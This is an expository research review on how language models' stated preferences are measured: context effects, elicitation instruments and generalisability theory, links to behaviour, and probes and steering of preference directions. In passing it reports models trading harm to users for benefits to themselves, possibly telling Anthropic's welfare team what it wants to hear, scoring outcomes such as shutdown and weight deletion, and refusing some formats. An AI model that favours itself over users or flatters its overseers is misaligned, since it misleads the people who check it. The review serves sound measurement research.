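Suppose a language model picks "100 elephants are saved" over "100 dogs are saved" in 80% of replies, whichever option comes first. An experimenter can put that result through three tests, each harder to pass than the last. She can rephrase the question, asking which outcome is better instead of which one the model prefers. She can change the surrounding task, for example by having the model make the choice while writing a news article. Or she can change the elicitation instrument (the prompt format and the scoring rule), for example by asking how many dogs the model would treat as equal to 100 elephants.

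Each test a preference passes justifies a broader claim about it. A preference that survives rephrasing doesn't depend on one choice of words. One that survives a change of task may predict the model's choices in ordinary use, where people rarely ask about elephants and dogs in isolation. The experimenter can attribute a preference to the model without specifying how she measured it only if the preference survives a change of measurement method.

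Rephrasing the prompt is the most common test. For a fair comparison, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires every version of a prompt to have the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring. Published preferences often pass the rephrasing test. When Mazeika and colleagues reworded their questions, their utility scales kept nearly the same order, and Claude Mythos Preview rarely departed from its usual answer across 30 rewordings and orderings. Neither check placed the choice within a larger task.

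### Choosing while doing something else

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of deployment context, the larger task within which a model makes a choice. They added one line before the question to announce the task and another after the options to tell the model to reason within it. The tasks were to write a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. A fifth, neutral version contained only the question. The models could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before choosing A or B.

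Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 together made over 1.2 million choices, about half of them between countries. The researchers paired 15 countries in every possible way and asked six questions about each pair. Four were subjective, such as which country has "cooler people". The two factual questions were which country is more democratic and which has a higher life expectancy. Each model answered every question 20 times in both orders in every context.

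For each model and question, the researchers tested whether two contexts led to different winners. The difference was statistically significant in 37% of the 300 tests (40% for subjective questions and 31% for factual ones), whereas chance alone would produce about 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, with significant differences in 33 of its 60 tests, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least, with 15.

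Trhlik and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with paraphrased questions and different temperatures to test whether any change to the prompt would have had the same effect.

| What changed | Tests | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | 60 | 22 (37%) |
| Wording of the question | 30 | 3 (10%) |
| Temperature | 150 | 8 (5%) |

The result for temperature is what chance alone would produce. The result for wording is less certain, because 3 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from 3% to 26%. The researchers ran these controls on only one model, which they chose because it was the open-weight model most sensitive to context. The gap between context and wording could be smaller for the other models.

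One way to judge the size of these differences is by how much the gap between the average ranks of Global North and Global South countries changes across contexts. In a ranking of 15, this gap changed by an average of 1.9 places for subjective questions and 0.4 for factual ones.

The direction of the movement was more consistent than its size. Relative to its own average, each of the five models favoured the Global South more in the video script and the Global North more when the prompt contained only the question. Francisco Kerche and colleagues had earlier asked GPT-4o-mini such bare questions 20.3 million times, and concluded that the model systematically favours the Global North. Trhlik and colleagues didn't test that model, so their results don't show whether its answers would change in other contexts. But the results suggest that a bare question is itself a context that shifts answers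 towards the Global North. The models' reasoning in the neutral condition was also formal and hedged, closer to the school essays than to the Reddit posts.

### What moved on the utility scale

In the other half of the study, the models chose between 50 outcomes, including nuclear war, a cure for Alzheimer's disease, gaining or owing money, saving animals and preventing a death in one of seven world regions. The researchers fitted a separate Thurstonian scale to each model's choices in each context.

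The order of preferences stayed broadly the same across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between two contexts. Still, the 50 outcomes moved by an average of 2.5 places, and about 61% changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. Outcomes about saving animals or human lives moved most. World events moved least, probably because few contexts could make an outcome like nuclear war preferable.

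Small shifts can matter when they reverse a comparison people care about. For six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing the video script, and for none in the other three contexts. An experimenter who had used only the school essay could have reported that Claude puts the integrity of AI systems above human life.

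The exchange rates between outcomes varied more across contexts than the ranks did. Trhlik and colleagues set "no change" to zero on every scale, divided one outcome's utility by another's to get an exchange rate, and compared that rate across the five contexts. For the median pair, the largest rate was 2.47 times the smallest. This factor was 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.68 for Claude. The models' exchange rate between money and a human life changed by a factor of 1.89.

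These factors probably overstate the effect of context. The largest of five numbers divided by the smallest is always at least 1, and random variation alone pushes it higher. The typical shift between two contexts was 1.55. The researchers ran their paraphrase and temperature controls only on the country questions, so we don't know how large the factor would have been if they had repeated one context five times.

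Ratios are also unstable when a utility is close to zero. Suppose an outcome has a utility of 0.1 in one context and 0.3 in another, and all variances are 1. The model then picks it over "no change" 53% of the time in the first context and 58% in the second, a small change in behaviour that triples the ratio. This instability may explain why the ratio moved by a factor of about 38 or more for the most extreme 5% of pairs. It is another reason to publish choice rates alongside exchange rates.

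A model's choices may change with context even if its preferences don't. A person who writes both school essays and video scripts might pick different examples for each without changing her mind. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the context changes what a model prefers or only its guess about what the user wants. Either explanation is plausible for the subjective questions. Differences on the factual questions are harder to justify, since a country's life expectancy is the same in an essay and a video. Yet Claude's choices on the life expectancy question differed significantly between 6 of the 10 pairs of contexts.

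The cause doesn't matter for predicting what a model will write. A newspaper that uses a model to draft articles needs to know what the model chooses in that task. Someone who wants to know what the model itself values can't pick one of the five contexts as the true one, but has stronger evidence for the preferences that all five share.

### Who is asking

Anthropic ran a narrower test of context for its system card on Claude Opus 4.8, published in May 2026. As in the tests of Mythos Preview, the model chose between changes that would benefit it and benefits to users. The changes included being consulted before feature steering, a technique that alters a model's behaviour by changing its internal state. In the standard prompt, Anthropic told the model the question came from the company's model welfare team. In a second version, it did not mention the company.

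When the company was named, the model most favoured having input into its training and into the deployment of its successor. When the company wasn't named, these two options fell from first and second place to ninth and twelfth. Consultation about red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, rose nine places, and an option concerning abusive users rose five. Both rose because the model chose nearly every option less often, and their rates fell less than the others'. The ability to end conversations, continued deployment and better memory stayed near the bottom in both versions.

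Anthropic attributes the fall to the model's reasoning. When the prompt didn't mention the company, the model described having a say in training as speculative and doubted that its views would carry any weight. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds this unconvincing, because such a request is speculative no matter who asks. In *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, he suggests the model may be telling the welfare team what the team wants to hear.

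An experimenter could test the two explanations by changing who the prompt says is asking. If the model cares whether its answer will have an effect, it should also rank input into training highly when the asker is an outside auditor whose recommendations Anthropic has promised to follow. If it is trying to please, its ranking should depend on what the asker seems to want, even when the asker has no power to act. Either way, the claim that Opus 4.8 most wants a say in its training is true only for prompts that name Anthropic.

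The card also varied who received the benefits. When they went to another instance of the model instead of the one answering, the average rate of choosing them barely changed, from 44% to 46%, but this average hid larger changes for individual options. The rate for the ability to end a conversation was 36 points higher for the other instance, and the rate for learning whether its advice had helped was 18 points lower.

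Sometimes a model's reasoning shows that a prompt doesn't measure what its designers intended. While testing Claude Opus 5, Anthropic noticed that the model often chose a benefit for itself over preventing harm to a user because it assumed it would refuse to cause the harm anyway. Anthropic rewrote the prompt to rule out this assumption, reran all its models, and warned that the results aren't comparable with those in earlier cards. Under the new prompt, every model became less willing to accept harm to users. The order of priorities was steadier, since Opus 5's ranking of the benefits agreed with Opus 4.8's at 0.94.

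The new prompt may also have made the models' choices depend more on one justification. Models often say that a benefit to themselves would also help users, so Anthropic recalculated the rates without the replies that gave this reason. This lowered Opus 4.8's rate only slightly in the earlier card but by 10 points in the later one, where Opus 5's rate fell from 41% to 26%.

### Five instruments for the same outcomes

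Trhlik and colleagues changed the task but kept the instrument the same. Hung instead kept a single neutral context and used five instruments to test the same eight models on the same 15 outcomes.

| Instrument | What the model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Picks one of two described states | Thurstonian utility |
| Intensity ramp in numbers | Collects points until a cost on a numbered scale becomes too high | Level at which it stops |
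| Intensity ramp in words | The same, with the cost described in words | Level at which it stops |
| Exchange rate | States how much of one outcome equals another | Logarithm of the rate |
| Self-prediction | Predicts its own next choice | Thurstonian utility |

The outcomes include shutdown, loss of memory, human oversight, criticism and repetitive work. Each model went through each instrument five times at temperature 1.

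To find out how much of a score is due to the model, Hung used generalisability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. In essay marking, for example, a pupil's mark depends on how well the pupil writes, but also on the topic and the marker. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats the pupil as the object of measurement, and the writing tasks and raters as "facets", conditions that could have been different. The analysis first estimates how much of the variation in marks comes from each source, then calculates how reliable the marks would be with more tasks or raters.

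Hung's object of measurement is a model's profile, meaning how it scores the 15 outcomes relative to one another. The facets are the instrument and the repeat. The analysis gave these variances:

| Source of variation | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.1883 | All models favour some outcomes over others |
| Instrument by outcome | 0.3124 | An instrument raises or lowers an outcome for all models |
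| Model by outcome | 0.0279 | A model departs from the others in the same way on every instrument |
| Model by instrument by outcome | 0.1963 | A model departs from the others in a way that changes with the instrument |
| Repeats | 0.3279 | Answers differ between runs of the same prompts |

Two of these rows, model by outcome and model by instrument by outcome, describe how models differ. They sum to 0.2242, of which 0.1963, or 87.6%, changes with the instrument. Only the remaining 12.4% would carry over to another instrument.

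### How many instruments would be enough

The generalisability coefficient is the share of variance in a measured profile that would recur under a fresh draw of instruments and repeats. With n_i instruments and n_r repeats of each, it is

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{mo}}{\sigma^2_{mo} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mio}}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{e}}{n_i\,n_r}}$$

where σ²_mo is the model-by-outcome variance, σ²_mio is the three-way variance and σ²_e is the variance between repeats. For five instruments and five repeats, this gives

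$$G = \frac{0.0279}{0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25} = \frac{0.0279}{0.0803} \approx 0.348$$

For one instrument and one repeat, the denominator is 0.0279 + 0.1963 + 0.3279 = 0.5521, and the coefficient falls to 0.05. If a study uses a single instrument once, about a twentieth of the variance in the profile it reports would therefore be reproducible.

The formula also shows how to spend a fixed budget. Suppose an experimenter can afford 25 measurements of each outcome.

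| Design | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| 1 instrument, 25 repeats | 0.12 |
| 5 instruments, 5 repeats each | 0.35 |
| 25 instruments, 1 repeat each | 0.57 |

Unlimited repeats of one instrument would raise the coefficient only to 0.124, because repeats reduce only the last term in the denominator. Psychologists conventionally ask for 0.80 before using a test to decide about an individual case. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments with five repeats, or 29 with unlimited repeats. According to Hung, the studies published so far have produced four families of instrument.

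Other studies have also found that results depend on the prompt. Some researchers use a direction in a model's hidden state to detect whether the model treats a prompt as a test. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found that the ranking of models on such a measure changed with the prompt, so averaging over more prompts helps but adding test items doesn't. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), the dollar values implied by models' answers depended on how the questions were asked and on which model answered. By contrast, *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) used generalisability theory to compare three kinds of prompt and found that they accounted for little of the variance.

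Hung's coefficient measures only how reliably the study can detect what sets one model apart from the others. Someone may instead want to know whether a model ranks oversight above shutdown, whether or not every other model does too. For that question, the variance that all models share counts as signal, and the shifts that an instrument causes in all models count as error. The same arithmetic then gives a coefficient of about 0.65 with five instruments and 0.21 with one use of a single instrument. Together, the five instruments measure the order that models have in common fairly well, but they measure each model's departures from it poorly.

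### The null floor and agreement between instruments

Hung's instruments aren't equally precise. The forced choice draws on 30 comparisons for each score and a ramp on only five levels, so their scores would differ even if they measured the same thing. To see how much of the 87.6% this could explain, Hung generated 200 artificial studies of the same size in which each model had one fixed profile that drove all five instruments. The share that appeared to change with the instrument still averaged 27.8%. It was below 36.5% in 95% of the studies and never exceeded 44.2%, well short of the 87.6%.

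The 36.5% is the null floor, and Hung had decided in advance to claim an effect only for the part of the estimate above it. The real estimate is far higher, and it stayed between 77.7% and 93.4% when Hung removed any one instrument, any one model, or four outcomes that the verbal ramp couldn't grade by intensity.

The instruments gave similar results mainly when they were closely related. Averaged over the eight models, the profiles from forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99, and those from the two ramps at 0.86. Forced choice correlated at 0.01 with the numerical ramp and −0.29 with the verbal one. An experimenter who checked a forced choice only against self-prediction could easily mistake their near-perfect agreement for confirmation.

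These figures look much worse than the correlation of 0.96 between contexts in Trhlik and colleagues' study, but that correlation is probably high largely because the outcomes included extremes. The same is probably true of the correlations that Mazeika and colleagues found. Hung's outcomes are closer together, so small differences between instruments can change their order. To compare the effects of context and instrument, someone would have to vary both for the same outcomes, which Hung suggests as the next step.

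### Outcomes that held up and outcomes that didn't

Hung also calculated a separate coefficient for each outcome, which measures how consistently the five instruments and their repeats rank the models on it.

| Outcome | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Human oversight | 0.894 |
| Criticism | 0.769 |
| Properties of a successor model | 0.746 |
| Engaging work | 0.624 |
| Repetitive work | 0.460 |
| Free time | 0.382 |
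| Shutdown | 0.305 |
| Weight deletion, less computing power, leaving a distressing conversation, memory | 0 |

The remaining four outcomes fall between 0.09 and 0.29. Human oversight is the only outcome above 0.80. Models that were more willing than others to accept oversight on one instrument tended to be more willing on the other instruments too, but even for this outcome, a single answer on one instrument would have a coefficient of only about 0.36.

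A coefficient of 0 doesn't mean that the models were indifferent. They gave different scores for weight deletion, but the differences between models changed with the instrument more than for any other outcome. Three of the four outcomes at 0 bear on decisions that Anthropic has already made. The company has committed to keeping the weights of retired models, and some Claude models can end a distressing conversation. Hung's results don't show that these policies are mistaken, but they don't support a claim that one model cares about such matters more than another.

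Reporting the coefficients to three decimal places makes the ranking of outcomes look more certain than it is. Each coefficient rests on differences among only five models. In a comparable analysis, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measured five models' safety on four benchmarks with four kinds of scaffold, the software around a model, and found a coefficient of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Hung's figure for oversight is also the highest of 15, and the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high.

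### Refusals depend on the instrument

Unscorable replies may be as informative as scorable ones. Across Hung's eight models, 92.3% of replies to the verbal ramp were usable, compared with 71.9% of replies to the exchange-rate question, which the models refused in 8.6% of cases. A refusal rate measured with one instrument is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will refuse another.

Most of the unusable answers came from a few models. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a usable answer every time. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 63.3% of cases and refused in 18.4%. Every exchange rate it gave was exactly zero, so it had no profile for that instrument. Hermes 3, a version of Llama 3.1 70B that another company trained further, gave usable answers only 37.1% of the time, mostly because its replies were garbled or ran past the length limit.

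The analysis requires a score for every combination of model, instrument, outcome and repeat, so Hung dropped Claude, Hermes and Llama. The 87.6% therefore applies to five models that usually answer whatever the format. Models that don't give usable answers on some instruments might have preferences that depend even more on the instrument, or they might have steady preferences that the usable answers don't show.

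The missing replies also made a comparison between Hermes and Llama inconclusive. Both models started from the same weights and differ only in later training, so a difference in their preferences would have to come from that training. Their profiles correlated at only 0.05, but Hermes gave so few usable answers that its profile barely correlated with any other model's, and noise could explain the low correlation.

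### How much weight the estimate can bear

Hung did the study alone in a short research sprint, and several of its choices could affect the result. The scores have different units, so Hung standardised them for each combination of model and instrument, giving each set of scores the same average and spread. This removes any overall difference between models, so the analysis would not detect it if one model disliked all 15 outcomes and another was comfortable with all of them.

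Standardising can also inflate noise. Suppose a model stops at almost the same level of a ramp for every outcome, between 4.9 and 5.1. After standardisation, these differences count as much as those of a model whose stopping points run from 1 to 9. Random variation in the first model then looks like a profile, and because it won't match the other instruments, it adds to the share that changes with the instrument. The artificial studies may not account for this, depending on how much the planted profiles varied.

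The source for the verbal ramp described only unpleasant outcomes, so Hung had to write the wording for pleasant ones. Both negative correlations between instruments involve this ramp, and Hung accepts that an error in the direction of its scale could have caused them. The main estimate doesn't depend on the ramp, though, since removing any one instrument left the share between 81.3% and 93.4%.

Hung also used only one deployment context and one wording of each prompt, and didn't build the planned instrument based on behaviour in a task. More varied methods might agree less than these five did, or adding real tasks might reveal a preference that none of the question formats measures clearly. The safest conclusion is that the choice of instrument accounted for most of the measured differences between these five models. The exact percentage and the figure of 38 instruments could change considerably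 in a larger study.

### What a report of a preference should disclose

A reader can't judge how far a preference extends without knowing what the experimenter held constant. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines* explains that averaging over more items, paraphrases and repeats reduces the random error within a design. Making more calls doesn't reduce the effects of the temperature, the model or the scoring method, so the experimenter should average over several designs or report the result for each setting.

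A report of a model's preference should therefore include:

- the full prompt, including the system prompt, any surrounding task, any stated goal and whoever the prompt says is asking
- the exact model version, the date, the temperature, the reasoning setting and the length limit
- the instrument, its scoring rule, and any standardisation or choice of zero point
- the choice rate in each order of the options, with the number of calls behind it
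- the share of refusals, neutral answers, garbled replies and truncated replies for each model and instrument
- every model, outcome or reply that the experimenter excluded, and why
- the result in every context and with every instrument she tried, including those that disagreed
- the reliability of each outcome separately, since an average can hide one that failed

The experimenter can't run 38 instruments, and most claims don't need them. Two instruments from different families and two or three realistic contexts would catch many of the failures described here. If the budget doesn't allow this, the experimenter can still narrow the claim. For example, she can replace "Opus 4.8 wants input into its training" with "Opus 4.8 ranked input into its training first among changes to its circumstances when told that Anthropic's welfare team was asking, and ninth when the prompt didn't mention the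 company."

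## Comparing elicited preferences with behaviour and internal states

If a language model really has a preference, it should affect what the model does when nobody asks about it. For example, if a model consistently ranks one charity above another, an experimenter can test whether it recommends that charity to a donor, refuses fewer requests that would benefit the charity, or works more carefully when the charity stands to gain. She can't tell the model to act on its ranking, because that would measure compliance. She also has to run each test in a new conversation, or the model could read its earlier answer and match it.

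The same reasoning applies to a model's internal states. If the model favours some options, its hidden states should differ between those options and the rest. Changing the hidden states along that difference should then change its choices.

### Advice, refusals and effort

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, compared preferences with behaviour in five frontier models from two companies. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) don't name the models. They don't say what kind of entity the models ranked, only that there were 72 and that a person could donate money to each.

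They first asked each model to choose between the entities in every possible pair and turned the choices into Elo ratings. They also had each model rank 36 of the entities in a single list. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 or 0.92 for every model. The researchers then ran three kinds of test in separate conversations:

- **Donation advice:** A lottery winner asks which of two entities should get $1,000, or how to divide $100,000 among 36.
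- **Refusals:** The software repeats a request until the model gives a usable answer, up to 100 times, and counts the attempts.
- **Task performance:** A user promises to donate prize money to a named entity if the model helps them win a competition. The model answers yes-or-no questions about short passages (a benchmark called BoolQ) or carries out longer tasks with software tools.

| Test | Link with the preference ranking |
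|---|---|
| Advice between two entities | 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Advice on dividing $100,000 | 0.80 to 0.91 in all five models |
| More refusals of donation advice for less-preferred entities | 0.57 to 0.83 in all five models |
| Accuracy on 9,427 BoolQ questions | 0.55 and 0.64 in two models, −0.24 to 0.15 in the others |
| Success on longer tasks | No significant difference in any model |

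The preferences predicted advice very well, refusals fairly well and performance hardly at all. Even the model with a correlation of 0.64 on BoolQ showed a tiny effect, answering 88.9% of questions correctly for its least-preferred entities and 89.5% for its most-preferred ones. With thousands of questions per entity, accuracy can rise steadily enough to give a high rank correlation even if the total rise is less than one percentage point. Another model tended to do slightly worse for entities it preferred, but this result was statistically significant only in a second set of 3,270 questions.

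The longer tasks had too few runs to reliably detect an effect this small. Slama and colleagues compared each model's five favourite entities with its five least favourite, using 1,325 runs per group on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, and 400 on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. For a model that succeeds half the time, a rough calculation gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap in success rates of about 5 percentage points on GAIA and 10 on Cybench.

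One suggested explanation is that training models to be helpful overrides weak preferences when a user needs a task done. Another is that the rankings reflect associations learned from text, which may be enough to make the rankings consistent but not to change how well a model works.

### When the question and the test share their wording

The strong result for advice is also the easiest to explain without assuming that the model has preferences. Slama and colleagues measured preferences by asking which entity "has the most positive impact on the world", which is a criterion instruction. A lottery winner asking where to donate wants nearly the same judgement, and the prompt about the $100,000 included an instruction to give more to "more useful" entities. A model with no preferences about the entities could give matching answers by estimating impact both times.

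In a control task, the models sorted the entities alphabetically. They did this almost perfectly, and the alphabetical order didn't correlate with the preference ranking. This shows that the ranking isn't arbitrary, but it doesn't show whether the ranking reflects a preference or an estimate of impact.

To separate them, an experimenter could collect one ranking by impact and another from a question that names no criterion, such as which entity the model would rather help. She could then calculate how well the preference ranking (p) predicts the donation ranking (d) once the impact ranking (m) is held constant:

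$$r_{pd \cdot m} = \frac{r_{pd} - r_{pm}\,r_{dm}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{pm}^2)(1 - r_{dm}^2)}}$$

Suppose preference and donation correlate at 0.96, preference and impact at 0.98, and donation and impact at 0.97. The partial correlation between preference and donation, controlling for impact, is then 0.19. Almost all of the 0.96 correlation would therefore come from a shared judgement about impact.

Shared wording is a weaker explanation for the refusals, since the number of attempts isn't an answer to a question about impact. But developers often train models to stay neutral on contested subjects, which could lead to refusals, and a contested entity might also get a low impact rating. The models' stated reasons fit this explanation. In three of the five models, appeals to neutrality made up 27–30% of refusals involving the least-preferred quarter of entities, and only 1–2% for the most-preferred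 quarter. A reader can't check how many entities were controversial without knowing which ones were on the list.

### From a principle to a case

Comparing a model's answers to abstract questions with its concrete decisions removes some of the wording the two measures share, but they may then measure different things. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 23 general questions, each in 11 wordings. They then wrote 124 scenarios that changed one detail at a time, such as the number of people at risk, the decision-maker's gender or what other people had chosen.

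GPT-4.1 agreed that it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to make a self-driving car swerve into one person to save five pedestrians, but not into two people. In another pair of scenarios, it preferred a very attractive partner to one with a higher income when playing Peter, but preferred the higher income when playing Kate, who had the same looks and salary as Peter. When asked why, it cited compatibility and didn't mention gender.

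They measured the gap between principle and practice as

$$D = |P(A \mid \text{scenarios}) - P(A)|$$

where P(A) is the share of general questions in which the model endorses principle A, and P(A | scenarios) is the share of scenarios in which its choice fits that principle. In their worked example, a model endorses paying people by contribution in 9 of 11 wordings and follows that principle in 5 of 10 scenarios, so D is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. The average was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini.

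These averages include a good deal of noise. Each question has only five or six scenarios, and D can't be negative, so chance alone tends to make it positive. By a rough calculation, a model that followed a principle 70% of the time in both settings would still have an average D of about 0.2.

Some of the general questions also don't test the principle behind the scenarios. Whether "people prioritize physical attractiveness" when they choose partners is a question about human behaviour, so a model can answer it accurately whatever Peter and Kate choose. Accepting one death to save five doesn't commit anyone to accepting two deaths. The dependence on gender is better evidence of inconsistency, because the two scenarios differ in nothing else.

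Gu and colleagues also calculated a second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{KL} = \sum_i P(i \mid \text{scenarios})\,\log_{10}\frac{P(i \mid \text{scenarios})}{P(i) + 0.001}$$

The divergence was higher for GPT-4.1 (0.70) than for Gemini (0.42), which has been interpreted as a deeper change in GPT-4.1's internal principles. But both measures use only counts of the models' answers, so neither can show what happens internally. The divergence mainly gives extra weight to changes in models whose answers start out unanimous. It is 0.91 if support for a principle falls from 100% to 60%, but 0.15 if support falls from 70% to 30%, even though the majority changes sides only in the second case.

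Claude gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions, so the researchers left it out of the comparison. It did choose in the scenarios, but where it had given a neutral answer, there was no stated principle to compare the choice with.

### Moving between rooms

Movement differs more from a stated preference than any multiple-choice answer does. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) first asked Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet what they would like to talk about. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 mostly named consciousness and understanding, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet often named AI and creativity.

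The researchers then placed each model in a virtual building with four rooms, each with 20 letters. One room held letters on the model's favourite topics, and the other three held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. The prompt described the model only as an AI agent reading letters. After a tour of all the rooms, the model could move, read or wait.

In one condition, movement was free throughout. In another, the model had a budget of 200 coins, and after four letters it had to pay 20 to enter the favourite-topic room and 2 to enter the criticism room. In a third, it earned 2 coins for entering the favourite-topic room and 20 for entering the criticism room. Each model had ten sessions per condition. The table shows the average share of letters that came from the favourite-topic room. An even spread would give 25%.

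| Model | Free movement | Entry costs coins | Entry earns coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26% | 27% | 19% |

When Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 could move freely, they read the letters that matched their stated interests. Tagliabue and Dung take this as evidence that the models' statements and behaviour reflect the same preference. A simpler explanation is that both models would rather discuss almost any open-ended subject than do chores or read insults. Putting another model's favourite topics in one of the rooms would test this.

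Opus 4's comments about the criticism predicted its movement less well. It reported discomfort with those letters, but when it could move freely, it read about two of them per session, as many letters as it read in the coding room or the repetitive room.

The coins are difficult to interpret because they couldn't buy anything beyond entry to the rooms. A model could enter a room once and read several letters there, and in the sessions with a recorded balance, Opus 4 never finished with fewer than 128 of its 200 coins, so paying ten times more for the favourite room was hardly a sacrifice. Earning coins still changed behaviour a great deal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept walking in and out of the criticism room and collected 1,150 coins on average, while in one session Opus 4 stopped in the hallway and resolved not to visit rooms for the money. A coin counter may act as an unstated criterion, like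 the sentence about earning money in Phelps and Russell's dictator game. If so, this condition shows how readily a model adopts a score as its goal rather than how much it likes a topic.

The same study tested verbal reports alone, using a 42-item psychological wellbeing questionnaire with statements on topics such as autonomy and purpose in life. Scores range from 42 to 294. The researchers put each item to the model in a separate conversation and repeated the questionnaire about 20 times, with and without an unrelated addition to the prompt.

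| Addition to the prompt | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 178 | 170 | 210 |
| Put the reply in a code block | 204 | 191 | 213 |
| End each sentence with a random mathematical symbol | 194 | 172 | 194 |
| First rate a fictional dialogue for a newspaper | 199 | 202 | 253 |
| Assume a dislike of cats | 195 | 198 | 236 |

Scores varied little within one version of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points for Opus 4, but asking for a code block raised that model's score by 26 points. Some additions, such as the dialogue about two people who feel insecure, might reasonably affect a self-assessment, but asking for a code block shouldn't.

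The low scores may partly reflect caution. A model that answers "neither agree nor disagree" to every item scores 168, close to Sonnet 4's 170 and not far from Opus 4's 178. If an extra task makes these models hedge less, their scores can rise without any change in what the questionnaire is supposed to measure. Tagliabue and Dung found that the answers stayed coherent within each version of the prompt, and compared the shifts to a radio jumping between stations. They are unsure whether either experiment measured welfare.

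### Reading a preference from hidden states

Researchers who can inspect a model's internals can look for preferences there as well as in its answers. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for them in the hidden states of two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B.

They repeatedly showed a model two tasks from a pool of 6,000, recorded which one it chose to complete, and fitted a utility μ to each task, as Mazeika and colleagues did for outcomes. They then gave the model each task separately and recorded its hidden state x at the end of the user's message. Finally, they fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts the utility from the hidden state:

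$$\hat{\mu} = w \cdot x + b$$

The fitting procedure chooses w and b to make the prediction errors small on 4,000 tasks, and penalises large values of w to avoid memorising those tasks. The weights w form a direction in the space of hidden states. The further a task's hidden state lies along this direction, the higher the predicted utility.

On tasks the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic, such as mathematics, out of the training data and tested the probe on it, the correlations fell only to 0.83 and 0.87. A probe could do well just by recognising what a task is about, so the researchers trained a second probe on the output of a separate text-analysis model. The second probe predicted the utilities less accurately, which suggests that the hidden states contain information about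 the model's choices beyond a description of the task.

Predicting choices doesn't prove that the direction plays any part in making them. To test this, the researchers added the direction to Gemma's hidden states while it read one task and subtracted it while it read the other:

$$h' = h \pm c\,n\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Here n is the average length of a hidden state and c sets the strength. As c went from −0.06 to 0.06, the rate at which Gemma chose the boosted task rose from about 1% to 99%. A random direction of the same strength had no effect. The researchers chose this range after seeing the results, so the exact percentages are exploratory, but the choice of range can't explain a swing this large.

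The same methods had no comparable effect on Qwen, although the probe predicted Qwen's choices better than Gemma's. The direction may only correlate with Qwen's preferences without influencing them, or Gilg and colleagues may not have found the right way to intervene in a model with a different architecture.

### Does a persona change the preference or only its expression?

When a prompt tells a model to play a cruel character and it starts choosing harmful tasks, the model may still evaluate the tasks as before and only be acting the part, or the prompt may have changed the evaluation itself. The choices alone can't show which explanation is right, because both predict them. If the model is only acting, a probe trained on the ordinary assistant's activations should still score harmless tasks above harmful ones.

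Gilg and colleagues tested this with 500 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. They filled in a reply that carried out the request and recorded the probe's score at the end of the reply. The table shows the average score for harmful replies minus the average for harmless ones.

| Probe | No persona | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| On Gemma's hidden states | −4.52 | +1.15 |
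| On the text-analysis model | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Gemma's score reversed under the evil persona, which is evidence that the prompt changed an internal evaluation as well as the output. The text-analysis model, given the same prompt, still scored harmful replies lower. But the evidence for a full change of preference is limited to Gemma after the reply. At the end of the user's request, and at both points in Qwen, the gap shrank towards zero without changing sign.

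The probe also predicted part of the evil persona's preferences. The persona's utilities correlated with the ordinary assistant's at −0.15, so a probe that had learned only the assistant's preferences should have predicted them poorly. The probe's predictions correlated with the persona's utilities at 0.24, which is better than copying the assistant would achieve but accounts for only about 6% of the variance.

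The researchers could make the evil persona choose a harmless task by boosting the direction on that task. This is evidence against the direction representing obedience to the persona prompt, because boosting obedience should push the evil persona towards harmful tasks. The direction also tracked choices when the prompt left the decision open. For example, one prompt said that the model loves cheese but finds mathematics tedious, and the task was a mathematics problem about cheese. The change in the probe's score had a correlation of 0.88 with the change in the model's choices.

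These results weigh against simple obedience, but the probe's direction may represent how well something suits the character the model is currently playing. The probe also separates true statements from false ones, and this interpretation would explain why the ordering reverses on Gemma when the prompt tells the model to lie. A model that worked out what a cruel character would want and chose accordingly would produce the same pattern. The probe can't show whether that counts as the model's own preference.

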